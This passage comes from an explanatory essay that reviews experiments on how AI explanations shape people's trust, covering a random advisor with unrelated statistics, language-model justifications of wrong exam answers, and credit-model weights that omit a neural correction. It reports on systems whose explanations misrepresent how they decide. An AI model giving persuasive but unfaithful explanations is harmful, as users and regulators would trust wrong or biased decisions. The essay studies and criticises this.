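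In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), misleading explanations did change people's answers. The 162 participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person judged four cases on each of two topics. The system advising them picked its answers at random and was right in half of the cases. As in the song contest, people gave their own answer before they saw the system's.

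One group saw only the system's answer. The other also saw an explanation, for example that 86.36% of people with similar values for "the most influential features" had a low risk of stroke. Such figures came from real data but were unrelated to how the system reached its answer. The explanation also omitted the number of similar people.

People who saw explanations were more likely to switch to the system's answer when it disagreed with them (odds ratio 2.18). An effect of that size would raise a 25% chance of switching to 42%. The confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or much larger than the estimate. The explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and more willing to say they trusted the system.

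In the third experiment, reported in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their trust in AI answers to 40 exam-style questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written an explanation supporting each one.

Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that people trusted wrong and right answers almost equally. The averages behind this claim, 4.53 and 4.59 on a seven-point scale, cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust averaged 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones, which is still a small difference. People who said they had relied on their own knowledge distinguished the answers better, with averages of 4.47 and 5.76.

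Every answer in this experiment came with an explanation, so we can't tell how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. The researchers also discarded the explanations that another language model rated as least trustworthy, which makes the rest more persuasive than a typical sample. Participants only rated their trust and didn't have to make any decisions.

### Whether people can check the answer

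Spillner and colleagues and Sadeghi and colleagues both used a system that was right half the time, and both asked people for their own answers first. Only Sadeghi and colleagues found a clear effect on people's choices. They suggest that explanations matter most when people can't easily judge the answer. People who can tell that an answer is wrong have little need for an explanation, but others may treat the explanation as evidence that the answer is right.

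This fits the two experiments fairly well. The Eurovision participants could form their own opinion of a song after hearing part of it. They were right about two thirds of the time before they saw the AI's predictions, so they had good reason to ignore an AI that did no better than chance. In the water experiment, few people would have had an opinion about whether a given concentration of dissolved solids makes water unsafe, and Sadeghi and colleagues had deliberately left out the clear-cut cases.

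The 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions. In mathematics and logic, where a reader can work through the argument, people rated wrong answers 3.95 and right ones 4.98. In biology and medicine, they rated wrong answers higher, at 5.10 against 4.76.

Sadeghi and colleagues expected explanations to have the most influence on people who were least confident in their first answer, but found no evidence of this. Among people who were fairly confident, explanations raised the share who switched answers from under 25% to over 50%. Among people who weren't confident at, all the share rose from about 71% to 87%. Perhaps the least confident people were already so willing to switch that an explanation couldn't add much. The test was also too small to detect moderate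 differences between these groups.

The explanations also differed. A statistic about similar patients sounds like evidence about stroke, but a line from a song is a poor reason to expect that song to win. Fan and colleagues varied question difficulty and explanation style in one experiment, but every group saw explanations, so they couldn't measure whether explanations raise trust more when answers are hard to check. Sadeghi and colleagues' suggestion is therefore plausible but unproven.

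If it is right, credit decisions are a bad case, because a refused applicant can check her own data but not whether the lender's prediction about her is reasonable. The law students were in a similar position, since they had the names of the features but no decisions to compare them with.

### Accurate weights that leave part of a decision out

Readable weights can mislead people without any attempt to deceive them. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, present a credit model that adds a neural network to a logistic regression:

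log-odds of default = intercept + weighted features + network's correction

During fitting, a mathematical step removes from the network anything that a weighted sum of the features could express. This gives the weights a clear meaning, and a lender could print them like those of any logistic regression, but they describe only part of the model. Suppose an applicant's credit use goes up by one step. The weight on credit use adds 0.3 to her log-odds of default, but the network's correction falls by 0.5. Her predicted risk goes down, although someone reading the printed weight would expect it to go up.

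Medina-Olivares and colleagues propose three ways to check how much the weights leave out. They calculate the share of the variation in log-odds that comes from the weights, and the share of decisions that would change without the network. They also move each feature a little in the direction that should raise risk according to its weight, and count how often the full model's predicted risk goes down instead. These are the results on five of their eight datasets, before they added a penalty for unequal treatment of age groups. The last column is for the feature with the most such contradictions.

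| Dataset | Variation from the weights | Decisions that change without the network | Cases that contradict the weight's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 98% | 0.5% | 5% |
| MyHome | 94% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| UK Credit | 75% | 0% | 43% |
| Taiwan | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |

On the Thomas data, the weights describe the model almost completely. On the Taiwan data, they account for about half of the variation, and one feature's weight has the wrong sign for nearly half of the clients. That weight may look sensible and still misdescribe what the model will do, whereas the flipped sign in the flat-price example looked odd but correctly described what the formula would do.

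The zero for UK Credit is weak evidence that the network leaves lending decisions unchanged, because the check counts a decision as changed only if the predicted risk of default crosses 50%. Only 4% of applicants in this dataset defaulted, so the model probably puts almost nobody above 50%, with or without the network. If a lender refused anyone with a predicted risk above, say, 8%, the network could well change some of its decisions.

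The network improves predictions most on the dataset where the weights explain least. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it raised the AUC from 0.669 for plain logistic regression to 0.850. On the Thomas data, the AUC rose only from 0.589 to 0.597, so a lender would lose little accuracy by using plain logistic regression, whose weights fully explain its predictions. On the Give Me Some Credit data, dropping the network would mean many more mistakes about who will repay, so the lender has to choose between accuracy and a complete explanation. If it keeps the network, it shouldn't present the weights as the full explanation.

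### Remedies and the evidence for them

Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting people ask questions about the model. With their software, a judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get rules organised by race. The six law students who hadn't taken part in the main test tried this, and one said they would trust the model. Among students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said the same, which is a close result, but six people is a very small sample. This approach works only if people think to ask about race and whoever controls the software lets it give accurate answers.

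They also suggest explanations based on cause and effect, which they didn't test on people. These show whether the decision changes when one feature is changed and the others are kept fixed. In the lender example, changing "woman" to "man" reverses every refusal, while changing "part-time" to "full-time" reverses none. This test would immediately expose the consultant's surrogate, but it requires access to the model. It would also fail on a model like the one that marked down women's colleges, because gender isn't one of that model's inputs.

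Comparing results for men and women helps with that kind of model. Goyal and colleagues tested this by giving participants more information halfway through the experiment. They told everyone that the model's favourable predictions were too unevenly divided between men and women to meet an 80% standard. Some participants also learned how strongly each university was associated with gender.

When the model used applicants' universities, learning both facts made people more likely to recognise that it was unfair. They also predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants, which made their decisions fairer. Learning only about the unequal results had a similar effect if people also had the chart. This is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but part of the improvement may have come from practice, or from realising that the experiment was about fairness. The experiment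 can't rule this out because no group did the second half without learning about the model's bias.

A dishonest lender would not volunteer such figures, so somebody else would have to demand or calculate them. Regulators could calculate them without seeing the model's formula if they had its decisions and the applicants' genders. They would then know that men and women got different results, but not necessarily why.

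Another option is to show people similar past cases instead of features. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when the AI was wrong, feature-based explanations made people less accurate than they were without AI, while examples helped them stay about as accurate. The experiment on the fat content of meals had a similar result. But the comparison in the 2023 study was exploratory, and examples can mislead too. Sadeghi and colleagues' random system showed similar cases as justification for its answers.

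Researchers have not yet tested several other proposals on readers. Fan and colleagues suggest fixed templates for explanations, automatic checks of their figures and citations, and stronger warnings on hard questions. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest matching explanations to the system's confidence. That could backfire, since in one of the loan experiments a confident AI led people to follow it even when it was wrong.

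Lenders could also print Medina-Olivares and colleagues' checks next to the weights, for example as "these weights account for 53% of the differences between applicants' scores". That would at least warn readers that something is missing, but it wouldn't show them what. A high number can also give false comfort. For example, the explanation that persuaded 88% of the law students matched the biased model on 98.2% of defendants.
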